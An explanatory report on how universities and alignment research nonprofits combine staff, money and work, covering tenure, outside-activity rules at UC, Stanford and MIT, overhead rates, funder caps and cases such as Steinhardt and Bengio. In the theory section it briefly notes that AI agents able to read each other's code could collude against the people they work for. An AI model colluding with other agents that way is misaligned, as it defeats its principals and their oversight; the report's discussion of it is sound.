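# Hybrid arrangements between universities and alignment research nonprofits

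## What universities and nonprofits each offer alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. *Our priority research areas*, a list of open questions from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets two goals for the field. The first is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second is to design systems that don't attempt them.

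AI companies do a large share of alignment research. Universities and independent nonprofits do much of the rest, and they often compete for the same money. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its first round. The 60 winners included economists at Yale and MIT, a group at Stanford, and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some universities and nonprofits also work together. A hybrid arrangement is any standing arrangement in which a university and a nonprofit share the people, money or work of one research effort.

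Theoretical alignment research looks for mathematical reasons to trust or distrust a system. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians new to the subject, gives a small example. Two programs must each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and each can read the other's source code first. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can do so. To see why, write φ for the sentence "both FairBots cooperate" and □φ for "φ has a proof". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so arithmetic proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ, so both programs cooperate. No defector can trick a FairBot into cooperating, provided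 that arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs.

The result is relevant to AI agents that will deal with one another, but agents that can read each other could also collude against the people they work for. Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, and Levine lists as an open problem how long two concrete programs must search before they cooperate. This kind of work requires training in logic and long stretches of attention, but until recently it required hardly any hardware.

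Other theorists study how models learn. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, describes how models such as neural networks learn when many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Others look for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data grow. Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment researchers launched in 2026, hopes to prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, but does not expect to prove them for actual neural networks.

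### How a university group runs

A professor runs a research group somewhat like the owner of a small firm inside a very large one. The group is mostly doctoral students, with perhaps a few postdoctoral researchers on short contracts. A department employs the professor and expects them to teach.

In the United States, professors' job security comes from tenure. The American Association of University Professors' *Tenure* defines it as an indefinite appointment that the university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances such as a financial emergency. Professors first serve a trial period, which normally lasts at most seven years under the 1940 statement of principles quoted in Academe Blog's *Academic Due Process for Non-Tenure-Track Full-Time Faculty Members* (2015). Only about 21 percent of US academic staff have tenure.

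Each grant has a principal investigator, typically a professor. At Purdue Fort Wayne, whose rules are typical, this person leads the research, oversees its budget and is responsible for compliance with university, government and funder rules. According to *Responsibilities*, a UC Davis guide for investigators and department administrators, the investigator certifies about forty statements before a proposal is submitted, including one about protected marine mammals. The department starts routing the approval form 10 to 14 days before the funder's deadline so that it reaches the university's research office, which handles outside grants, 5 to 7 days before the deadline. The investigator must also recover full indirect costs, the share of a grant that a university charges for buildings, administration and other costs not tied to one project.

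Grant money mostly goes to the university rather than the investigator, according to the University of Maine's *Change of Principal Investigator*, so a professor who moves elsewhere cannot simply take the grant along.

### How a research nonprofit runs

A nonprofit has fewer layers. A board of directors, usually unpaid, is at the top. The National Council of Nonprofits' *Board Roles and Responsibilities* describes the board's three legal duties: care in using the organisation's assets, loyalty to its interests over board members' own, and obedience to the law and to the organisation's stated purposes. The board hires an executive director and approves the budget. University of Arizona Cooperative Extension's *Serving with Purpose* (2026) advises boards to leave staff and daily operations to the director.

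Staff work on ordinary contracts. According to the US government's *Termination guidance for employers*, every state but Montana allows jobs that either side can end at any time for any legal reason.

Donors pay for nearly all alignment research at nonprofits, and few of those donors are large. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers working on advanced AI. (Coefficient is also the magazine's main funder.) FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, announced more than $30 million from several donors in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. If a donor withdraws, a tenured professor still has a salary and an office, while a nonprofit researcher may need a new job within months.

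### Seven advantages

Universities have four advantages that matter for alignment research and nonprofits have three. An ideal hybrid would keep all seven.

The most obvious thing a university offers is a secure long-term post. The AAUP defends tenure mainly as a protection for academic freedom, but tenure also lets a mathematician spend five years on a problem they may not solve. It covers professors but not the students and postdocs who do much of the work. Not everyone with tenure wants to keep it. Daniel Murfet, for example, gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment.

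Universities also train researchers. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave argues that doctoral training is a strong way to learn to develop and judge research ideas, and that the usual alternatives, independent research and engineering jobs, are much worse at producing people who can lead a project. He favours the PhD even though he founded and directs a nonprofit, FAR.AI. Nonprofits have trainees too. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme outside the universities that pairs newcomers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years. Universities add years of supervision and a degree that other employers recognise.

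Universities put alignment researchers in contact with colleagues and reviewers who know what the field has already tried. According to Transformer, some researchers in natural language processing are frustrated that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, do not engage much with the mainstream venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. But peer review takes about three months at even the fastest conferences, says Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the nonprofit Apollo Research and compares this to three years elsewhere. The delay probably hurts a mathematician less than someone testing the newest model, because a theorem does not go out of date when the next model appears. Some overworked reviewers also use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

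Universities also offer public standing. A 2022 forum essay, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, concedes that universities are slow and bureaucratic but argues that they are how the world tells knowledge "from quackery". Funders have paid for this standing. In Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, one stated reason for the grant was that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the topic's place within machine learning. The evidence that this standing carries over to the public is weak. Surveys find wide trust in scientists generally, but nonprofits can employ scientists too.

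The first thing nonprofits offer is fast hiring and spending. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps university groups, gave examples in a funding application (BERI, 2017). The web contractor it had found for the Berkeley centre often made changes on the day they were requested. An administrator at the centre wrote that when it held a workshop outside normal hours, BERI's event coordinator helped at short notice and university staff could not. BERI selected these testimonials to win funding, but they fit what one would expect from the UC Davis timetable.

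The nonprofits' next advantage is in engineers and computing power, and it comes more from money than from legal form. FAR.AI, in *Research*, describes its niche as work that may be too large or resource-intensive for academia. But Open Philanthropy also recommended $2,587,634 over three years, through the university, for computing in one Berkeley professor's lab, and UK AISI offers its grantees computing for experiments beyond typical academic reach. Universities find it harder to hire engineers than to get computing power. A principal investigator at UC Davis must certify that every salary in a budget fits the university's scales, and Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Theorists once had little need for engineers or computing power, but Resolution wants to raise $100–150 million at the start, largely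 because it plans to have AI models do much of the mathematics and run the experiments.

The last advantage of nonprofits is that they can choose problems by mission. A nonprofit's director can move the whole staff to whatever seems most urgent, and the board has a legal duty to see that the work serves the stated purpose. University faculty set their own research direction, so a professor is free to choose alignment, but journals and hiring committees reward papers, and papers come most easily from problems with quick answers. One person who replied to the 2022 essay predicted that a university given an endowed chair in AI safety would spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing. OpenAI makes a related argument that independent teams are well placed to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that fit no company's roadmap. But a mission can also narrow a field when the same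 few donors fund everyone who shares it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed the leadership of the AI company Anthropic and associated grantmakers.

### Six forms of hybrid

In a joint appointment, a university and a nonprofit both employ the same researcher, with or without a formal agreement between them. Each controls its own funds and can end its half of the appointment. The university can also object to a conflict of commitment, meaning outside work that takes time or loyalty the researcher owes it. *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, in Communications of the ACM, calls an academic with a second affiliation the best of both worlds, though the second affiliation it discusses is with a company.

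A faculty member can also stay entirely on the university's payroll and collaborate with a nonprofit's staff, as mathematicians at the University of Melbourne have done with Timaeus. Each side pays its own people, so neither has to manage shared funds. Either side can end the arrangement if it loses interest.

A hosted centre is legally part of a university, which employs the researchers and holds the money, but outside donors pay most of the centre's costs. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to the university for the Berkeley centre, led by computer science professor Stuart Russell. The AI+Human Objectives Initiative at UT Austin, which has co-leaders from linguistics, philosophy and computer science, won a Coefficient Giving grant in 2025. The university can close such a centre, and donors can cut off most of its funding by not renewing their grants.

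A support nonprofit takes over the hiring, buying and paying that a university does slowly or not at all. BERI is the main example. The university still employs the professors and students, while the nonprofit employs extra staff and holds donors' money for the research group. Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 in 2017 for contractors and part-time staff to help the Berkeley centre, and a separate grant of $250,000 for machine learning engineers. A later grant of $1,126,160, listed by Good Ventures, went towards a computing cluster and someone to maintain it. Open Philanthropy describes BERI's services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". The nonprofit, the research group or the donor can each end the arrangement, and the group would survive with less help.

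A spin-out forms when people leave a university group to continue its work outside. The new organisation employs them and holds the money, and its board can close it. The university has a say only over any remaining ties, such as honorary titles or shared students. This form gives up the most security of the six, because founders who resign their university posts have no right to return.

An affiliated independent institute has its own board and funding, and its scientists hold posts at a partner university or teach for it. The institute usually pays them, while the university grants professorial titles and students' degrees. Either partner can end the affiliation under the terms of their contract, and the institute would still exist. The model is much older in basic science than in alignment research.

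### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of the argument about where alignment research belongs rests on opinion. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, another forum essay, tried to compare academic safety work with work from the effective altruism movement, the philanthropic community behind much of the field's funding. It applied a guessed discount to the academic work. A critic replied, also without measurements, that the movement did "something like 70%" of the work by value, and that the discount should therefore be much larger than 80 percent.

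Better evidence is scattered across several sources. Published university rules show what professors are allowed to do, though not whether they do it. Grant records show who received money and for what. In one survey, university groups described what a support nonprofit did for them. Other sources include institutional histories, jointly written papers, the later career choices of the people involved, and the long record of institutes in other sciences.

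These comparisons are uncontrolled, since nobody has assigned alignment researchers to universities and nonprofits at random, and the people who choose each differ from the start. People who expect superhuman AI within two years have little reason to begin a doctorate, and without one they can seldom become professors. The groups are few and often share donors, so a change in one funder's preferences can help or hurt several at once. Output is also hard to compare, because professors' papers and nonprofits' forum posts are vetted differently, and the value of a theorem may take decades to become clear. Even a large common pool of applicants, such as the Alignment Project's, would not solve these problems, because its assessors scored proposals partly on the team's capability, which depends in part on where the team already works.

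## University rules on professors who also work for nonprofits

A professor who wants a second post at a nonprofit usually needs the university's permission. The university's main concern is conflict of commitment, so its rules cover unpaid work as well as paid.

Universities in the United States usually limit professors' outside work to about one day a week. Harvard followed this limit for years as an unwritten custom, and The Harvard Crimson (1981) reported that it had appeared in a formal policy statement for the first time. The University of California (UC), Stanford and MIT now allow roughly the same amount of time but differ a good deal on what professors may do with it.

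### What three universities allow

The University of California limits professors' outside professional work in section 025 of its personnel manual (APM-025), *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020). A professor on a nine-month appointment may spend up to 39 days of the academic year on such work, and one on a twelve-month appointment may spend up to 48. Unused days do not carry over to the next year.

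UC sorts outside activities into three categories. Category I covers those most likely to cause a conflict, including a job elsewhere, research for another organisation, founding a company and any managerial position. The professor needs approval before starting, which at UCLA must come from the department chair, the dean and a vice chancellor. Approvals normally last one year and never more than five. Category II covers lighter work such as consulting, which the professor only has to report once a year. Time spent on activities in either category counts towards the 39 days. Category III, which includes reviewing manuscripts and giving conference talks, requires neither approval nor a report.

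A revision that took effect in July 2024 explicitly placed honorary and visiting appointments in Category I, even when they are unpaid. The University of California's *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2023) also states that compensation includes in-kind help, including office space, equipment and staff. A professor who takes no salary from a nonprofit but works with its engineers may therefore have compensation to report.

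Stanford allows 13 days of outside work a quarter, or 39 over three quarters. It is much stricter than UC about the roles professors may hold. Under Stanford's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment*, full-time faculty may not manage staff at an outside organisation or use a title such as "director" or "officer", though "Chief Scientific Advisor" is acceptable. Anyone who wants a significant management role normally has to take a full leave of absence, and a sabbatical does not qualify. Faculty on active duty also may not lead a funded project at another institution if Stanford could host it, though Stanford sometimes approves concurrent appointments at other research organisations.

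MIT lets faculty spend up to 20 percent of their working time on outside activities. Its *Key Policy Guidelines*, updated in December 2025, bar full-time staff from operational or management roles with titles such as CEO or president, and the ban explicitly covers foundations. Unlike Stanford, MIT lifts this ban during a sabbatical. A professor who wanted to run a nonprofit would therefore need prior approval at UC, a full leave at Stanford, and a sabbatical or a leave at MIT.

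### Board seats and students

The word "director" causes some confusion. Universities worry about professors working as research directors, who manage people and projects, but are fairly relaxed about professors sitting on a nonprofit's board of directors.

UC puts board service in Category II, which professors must report but don't need approval for. UCLA's *Appendix 19*, a set of answers for faculty, leaves unpaid service on a nonprofit's board out of that category, although the UC-wide text has no such exception. Stanford requires approval for most board seats, but service to American charities that pay no more than a modest honorarium is exempt and doesn't count against consulting days. MIT expects professors on outside boards to stay out of decisions that affect MIT.

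Involving students in outside work is more sensitive, because a professor who grades or supervises a student can easily pressure them into helping. At UC, a professor with academic responsibility for a student needs the department chair's written approval before involving them, paid or not. MIT advises faculty to avoid this. Stanford forbids it except in rare cases that both the dean and the department chair approve in writing.

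Stanford goes further, barring faculty who also work for an outside organisation from involving its staff in their Stanford research or Stanford employees in the organisation's work. Read literally, these rules allow a professor to have a university group and a nonprofit role but forbid the two teams from working together, even though collaboration is the main reason to have a hybrid. The teams could still collaborate under an agreement between the two institutions.

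Postdocs have less freedom than professors to do outside work. MIT gives postdocs no time for outside activities, so a professor's joint appointment does not extend to the rest of the group.

### One professor's year in days

The table shows how UC's limits apply to a professor on a nine-month contract who wants to direct research at a nonprofit and has the university's approval for the role. It is based on a year of 52 five-day weeks, or 260 working days, with 39 weeks in the academic year and 13 in the summer.

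| Arrangement | Academic year | Summer | Total | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time post, university salary all summer | 39 | 13 | 52 | 20% |
| Full-time post, no university salary in summer | 39 | 65 | 104 | 40% |
| The same, with teaching bought out | 39 | 65 | 104 | 40% |
| Unpaid leave for 13 weeks of the academic year, summer free | 91 | 65 | 156 | 60% |
| Half-time post, summer free | 117 | 65 | 182 | 70% |
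| Unpaid leave all year | 195 | 65 | 260 | 100% |

Professors who keep a full-time post can gain the most time for nonprofit work in summer. UC sets no limit on outside work in those months unless it is paying the professor, in which case the limit is one day a week. Many professors pay themselves a summer salary from their grants and would have to give it up to use the extra 52 days, so the nonprofit would probably have to replace that income.

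In a teaching buyout, a grant pays the department to have someone else teach a professor's course. This frees the professor's time but does not raise the limit on outside work at UC or Stanford, which both tie the limit to the percentage of the appointment, not the number of courses. At Worcester Polytechnic Institute, the wording that WPI (2025) replaced called for release from teaching, with no additional pay, when work on industry programmes took more than a day a week. A buyout is of little help with work for another organisation unless the university counts that work as part of the professor's own job.

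For the half-time post, UC prorates the 39-day limit to 19.5 days, and the professor is also free to use the 97.5 days of the academic year that the university no longer pays for. The limit does not apply during unpaid leave, though UC Santa Barbara's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities* notes that Category I work still needs approval. The full 39-day limit applies during a sabbatical because the university is still paying the professor.

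One day a week is enough to advise on research, read drafts and attend a weekly meeting. Of the 104 days in the second row, 65 fall in the summer, so a professor who directed a nonprofit would be there only one working day in five for the other nine months. A professor whose role requires a second day each week during the academic year needs leave, a smaller appointment or special permission to exceed the limit.

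Serving as a nonprofit's research director can be unworkable for a professor even within the limit on days of outside work. Stanford's rules bar the role because of its title and management duties. At UCLA, the more likely obstacle is applying for the nonprofit's grants, which is a large part of the job. According to UCLA's *2025-26 Annual Conflict of Commitment Memo (APM 025)*, faculty should submit research proposals through the university and need approval from two vice chancellors to apply through an outside organisation.

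### Five legal routes

Consulting is the simplest route. The nonprofit pays the professor as an independent contractor, while the university continues to pay salary and benefits. Stanford's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities by Members of the Academic Council* includes an addendum, which the client must sign or acknowledge, stating that Stanford provides neither insurance nor indemnity for the work. UC's liability and workers' compensation coverage excludes work outside the scope of university employment. Research may need approval even when it is labeled consulting, since UCLA puts any research paid for by another institution in Category I, which requires approval.

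With a **part-time appointment**, the professor has two employers. Each pays for its own share of the time and is normally responsible for the work done for it. Benefits are the weak point, since many employers offer full benefits only above a certain number of hours. Stanford has a formula for the outside days it allows part-time faculty each quarter:

13F + (1 − F) × 6 × 13

Stanford allows full-time professors 13 days of outside work a quarter. For part-time professors, it scales that allowance to the fraction of a full-time post they hold, then adds their time off duty, counted at six days a week for 13 weeks. A half-time professor therefore gets 6.5 + 39 = 45.5 days a quarter. But Stanford also requires a part-time professor's outside work to be separate and distinct from their Stanford duties, which is a difficult condition to meet for someone who studies the same alignment problem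 in both places.

A professor on unpaid leave works for the nonprofit, which pays their salary and usually their benefits, and carries the liability. The leave is temporary, but the professor keeps a university post to return to, unlike Daniel Murfet, who resigned from Melbourne.

In a **secondment**, the university lends a professor to the nonprofit. The university remains the employer and continues to pay salary and benefits, and the nonprofit normally reimburses it. Since the university has assigned the professor to this work, limits on outside activities should not apply. The contract between the two institutions settles who is liable for what.

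A **reimbursement contract** suits someone who works for a university and a nonprofit at the same time. One employer pays the person's full salary and benefits and bills the other for an agreed share. If a professor costs $250,000 a year with benefits and the nonprofit wants 40 percent of their time, it pays the university $100,000. The professor has one salary and one set of benefits, and the contract divides the liability between the two institutions. The employer can also be an outside organization. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, for example, employs investigators who work in university laboratories.

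For an alignment nonprofit that wants a lasting share of a professor's time, a reimbursement contract seems best in principle, but it is the hardest arrangement to get because the university itself has to sign. Agreements between institutions can relax the ordinary rules. The University of California's *New Clarifications and Policy Revisions* requires approval for an honorary or visiting appointment only when no campus agreement covers it, and MIT has separate guidelines for affiliates such as teaching hospitals and the Broad Institute, a large biomedical research centre. A nonprofit with ten employees has much less to offer a university than a hospital does. Without an agreement, the professor has to arrange the work alone. MIT's *Definitions* state that MIT is not a party to an individual's outside activity, and no MIT office will review or negotiate the contract.

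### What universities enforce

Professors mostly track their own time on outside work. MIT does not ask them to report hours or days. UC asks for days, but defines a day by "common sense and customary practice", which may vary by campus and discipline. UC Santa Cruz counts eight hours as a day, while Stanford counts ten for consultants who work by the hour, so 39 days would be 312 hours at Santa Cruz and 390 at Stanford. It is also unclear how professors should count work done on evenings and weekends.

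By 1981, Harvard professors were criticising the university's guidelines on outside commitments as unenforceable. The guidelines that replaced them left disclosure to each professor, and an editorial in The Harvard Crimson noted with approval that the new committee could only make suggestions to overburdened professors.

Universities now have more power to enforce their rules on outside work. UC department chairs review their faculty's annual reports, and at UCLA they must certify that the reports are complete when a professor comes up for promotion or another personnel decision. Jeske (2024), in *Academic Personnel Policy Issuance*, told deans and chairs at UC Riverside that professors who skip prior approval can be disciplined and lose "good standing", which in some pay plans means losing bonuses. Stanford can reclaim salary for days over the limit. UC Merced's *Overview of APM* (2024)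 advises administrators to ask for the outside contract before approving a request. The policies don't include figures on how often universities refuse requests or punish anyone.

Recent enforcement has also focused on foreign ties. UC's 2024 revision grew out of an audit of foreign influence on research, after federal funding agencies began pressing universities about it. Faculty strongly opposed the first draft, partly because they expected it to damage international collaboration, and UC narrowed it twice. Stanford requires faculty to disclose nearly all work for foreign organisations, including unpaid work, and its exemption for charity service covers only American charities. An American professor would probably face more questions about an honorary post at a foreign nonprofit than about a demanding one at a nearby American nonprofit.

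### Steinhardt at Berkeley and Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt holds a combination of posts that Stanford and MIT would not allow a full-time professor on active duty to hold. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as an associate professor of statistics at UC Berkeley and as co-founder and CEO of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds open tools for understanding AI systems. He also runs an AI research group at Berkeley, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*.

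Transluce's first tax return covers 29 May to 31 December 2024. The copy published by Siviq, a website with data on nonprofits, lists Steinhardt as president and CEO, working an average of 40 hours a week. Transluce paid him $162,500 for those seven months, plus $6,292 in benefits and other compensation. The two outside directors averaged three hours and one hour a week.

Forty hours a week from September to December comes to about 87 working days, more than twice UC's limit for a full academic year. This doesn't show that Steinhardt broke a rule, because Berkeley can grant leave, reduce an appointment or approve extra days, and the hours on a nonprofit's tax return are often estimates. Still, the job seems to have taken more than the ordinary one day a week. It is unclear which exception applied, what Berkeley paid him and how much he taught. It may be possible to find out, since UC's old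 paper form for reporting outside activities carried a notice that the information was a public record under California law.

### Bengio at Montréal and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design. LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that market and government pressures do not compromise its work. It began inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio had also founded. The World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio* lists the Gates Foundation and Schmidt Sciences among LawZero's supporters.

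Yoshua Bengio's website describes him as a full professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal, co-president and scientific director of LawZero, and founder and scientific adviser of Mila. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a national research position. An older biography, METR's *Yoshua Bengio*, lists him as Mila's scientific director, so he gave up running Mila but kept his professorship. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* still lists him as a core academic member.

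Bengio was LawZero's sole president at its launch, but LawZero later appointed Sam Ramadori as co-president and executive director to lead its growth. This leaves Bengio in charge of the science, the part of the job most like a professor's. MIT would still object to the title of co-president outside a sabbatical or leave.

Bengio's titles do not show how he divides his week, whether the Université de Montréal has reduced his teaching or put him on leave, or how much each organisation pays him. His case is also a poor guide to what other professors could negotiate, because he is the most cited computer scientist in the world and few universities would risk losing him over a limit on days of outside work.

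## Overhead charges, gifts and grants

The amount of a donor's $1 million award that reaches the research can vary by several hundred thousand dollars, depending on which rules apply. Most of the variation comes from indirect costs, also called overhead.

### How a university gets its rate

Western Carolina University's *Facilities and Administration Receipts Policy*, which follows federal rules, defines direct costs as those the university can trace to a particular project fairly easily and accurately, such as a postdoc's salary. Universities can't trace a heating bill or the cost of a payroll office that way, so they charge for overhead by adding a percentage to the direct costs.

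American research universities negotiate this percentage with the federal government. The two sides settle the rate using detailed cost data that the university supplies, prepared under federal cost principles, according to UC Davis' *Understanding Indirect (Facilities and Administration) Costs and Addressing Common Myths*. The rate is roughly the university's research overhead divided by its direct research costs. It is an average for the whole campus, so a logician and a chemist at the same university normally have the same rate. Top research universities often have rates of 60 to 70 percent, according to The Scientist's *Indirect Cost Caps*.

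A university's overhead rate has one part for facilities and another for administration. Federal rules cap the administrative part at 26 percent, so at least 34 points of a 60 percent rate must come from facilities. Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates & Recovery* (2026), a paper written for two university associations, gives this cap as a reason universities probably recover less of their true overhead than private companies do.

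The overhead rate usually doesn't apply to the whole budget. Harvard (2013) lets its schools choose between two bases, total direct costs and modified total direct costs. The modified base, which is standard for federal grants, leaves out equipment, building work, rent, student tuition and most of the money the university passes on to other institutions. A few universities use a narrower base. PennWest, a public university in Pennsylvania, applies its rate only to salaries and benefits. It charges 44.5 percent for work on campus and 23.2 percent for work elsewhere, where it doesn't have to provide the building.

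Exclusions can substantially lower the real charge. If tuition and computing hardware make up 30 percent of a project's direct costs, a 60 percent rate on the remainder comes to 42 percent of all direct costs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of research, spent about $26 billion on direct costs and $9 billion on overhead in 2023 (NIH 2025), a rate of about 35 percent. The economists Pierre Azoulay and Dan Gross, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Save Science Funding*, studied more than 350 research institutions and found that negotiated rates often exceed 50 or 60 percent, but universities receive much less.

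### One million dollars at two rates

Suppose a donor gives a university $1,000,000 in total for alignment research, and nothing in the budget is excluded from the base. Because the rate is a percentage of direct costs, not of the award, the amount that reaches the research is

award ÷ (1 + rate)

If a $1,000,000 award includes overhead, a 10 percent overhead rate leaves $909,091 for direct costs ($1,000,000 ÷ 1.10). A 60 percent rate leaves $625,000 ($1,000,000 ÷ 1.60), so overhead takes up 37.5 percent of the award.

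The difference of $284,091, enough to pay for a postdoc for about three years, is the main reason funders cap overhead. A private donor usually has a fixed amount to give, so overhead reduces what is left for research. A federal agency may see overhead differently, because it often comes on top of the sum the scientist asked for. In Statecraft's example, a scientist wins $1 million for direct costs and the university gets perhaps another $500,000.

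If the university's true overhead is 60 percent, $909,091 of research creates $545,455 of indirect costs. The donor has paid $90,909 of this, so the university has to find the remaining $454,545 elsewhere. A university that accepted only such grants would soon have trouble paying for its buildings.

Both calculations are correct, but the $454,545 is an average cost, and the university would not save that much by turning the money down. A mathematician who starts working on alignment mostly uses an office, a library and a seminar room that already exist. The campus-wide rate also covers laboratories and animal facilities that theorists don't use. A 10 percent cap is probably much closer to the real overhead cost of theoretical alignment research than to that of biology. Experiments on large models fall in between, since a computing cluster needs power, cooling and staff.

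Universities also have other reasons to accept grants that don't cover their full costs. NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), a brief from the largest American teachers' union, points out that a university can keep its research staff and avoid gaps in long projects by absorbing the shortfall. Absorbing it is harder for smaller institutions without large endowments.

Some foundations have conceded the universities' point. The Ford Foundation doubled its overhead rate on project grants from 10 to 20 percent and, in a statement reproduced by the University of California, admitted it had known all along that 10 percent did not cover the cost of running a project. Most foundations have not followed. Carnegie Mellon lists the Gates Foundation's rate for American universities as 10 percent and the rates of several smaller foundations as zero.

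These low figures are less of a problem for universities than they appear. UC Davis notes that foundations often accept as direct costs some expenses that federal rules make universities treat as overhead. A professor who can include a project administrator in the direct budget needs less money from overhead.

A funder can also make its cap easier for universities to accept by publishing it. The University of Utah accepts a low overhead rate from a private foundation if the foundation has published the limit and applies it to every recipient. A donor who asks for a lower rate on one grant has a weaker case.

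### What four funders of alignment research pay

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10 percent of direct costs. A $100 budget with $10 in overhead would exceed the limit, because $10 is about 11 percent of the $90 in direct costs. The university also may not charge overhead on money it passes to a subgrantee. If it received $1 million and passed $400,000 to a partner nonprofit, it could keep at most $54,545 for overhead, although it would still have to write the contract and monitor the partner's spending.

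Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays indirect costs only if it has agreed to them in writing. According to its *FAQs*, it then pays up to 10 percent of the total award, slightly more than Coefficient's limit of 10 percent of direct costs. The same limit applies to the foundation's programme for alignment and related work, whose *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the example of a $1 million award with no more than $100,000 in indirect costs.

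The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises donations, mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF expected its 2026 round to distribute $20–40 million across several causes, and it allowed a university to submit several applications if each came from a distinct lab or project. In its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, SFF asked charities with 100 or more employees to limit indirect costs to 15 percent of the total request. SFF has since replaced that form, so the limit may have changed.

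Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, applicants to the UK-led Alignment Project can claim no overhead, claim 20 percent of their labour costs, or calculate their own overhead and submit it for review. The 20 percent option needs no further paperwork and is much faster. The project pays all eligible costs, so an applicant who calculates a higher figure might get it, but the reviewers decide whether it is appropriate.

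The table applies each policy to an award of $1,000,000, although the Alignment Project pays in pounds. Its figure assumes the 20 percent option and a budget in which labour makes up 80 percent of direct costs.

| Funder | Most it pays for overhead | Overhead | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 10% of direct costs | $90,909 | $909,091 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10% of the award, if agreed | $100,000 | $900,000 |
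| Alignment Project | 20% of labour costs | $137,931 | $862,069 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (older form) | 15% of the request | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| A funder paying a full 60% rate | 60% of direct costs | $375,000 | $625,000 |

A university and a nonprofit that apply together also have to decide who receives the money. Schmidt Sciences prefers to pay everything to the lead investigator's institution, which then pays the others and reviews their reports. The Alignment Project signs only with the host organisation, and UK AISI lets only the host claim overhead. The other partner therefore gets nothing from the Alignment Project towards its overhead, whether that is a small nonprofit's rent and accounting or a university's buildings.

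### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a useful case because universities and nonprofits applied to it under the same rules. It started in July 2025 with £15 million, which was already large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. More backers later joined, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, and the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The average award was about £450,000.

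UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications, and more than half of them won funding. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

University researchers are prominent among them. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Four grants went to researchers at the universities of Toronto and Alberta, who each receive $165,000 (presumably Canadian) for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One of the four, Zhijing Jin, wants to use game theory to prove limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together.

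The winners included the nonprofit LawZero and a team at a research institute in Germany. The German team's grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). For-profit companies could also apply, but they were to receive investment in exchange for equity instead of a grant.

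The terms suit defined projects better than open-ended theory. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 4 to 6 months for projects the institute funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the programme in general. A grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the project but is not meant to cover a four-year PhD. It also can't pay to incorporate a new organisation, so a group planning to leave its university would need other money for that.

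It is unclear whether the programme will continue. In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round for that summer. UK AISI later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### When money counts as a gift

Universities have one office for donations and another for sponsored research, and the same cheque can face very different rules depending on where it goes. The University of Pittsburgh (2022) accepts money for a research project as a gift if the donor has charitable intentions. In practice this means that the donor

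- expects no commercial or private benefit from the research,
- gets no rights to the resulting intellectual property, and
- gets no right of first refusal on the results.

The donor may still ask for progress reports and accounts. Other universities are often stricter and treat a detailed work plan with deadlines, or a duty to return unspent money, as a sign that the funding is a sponsored grant.

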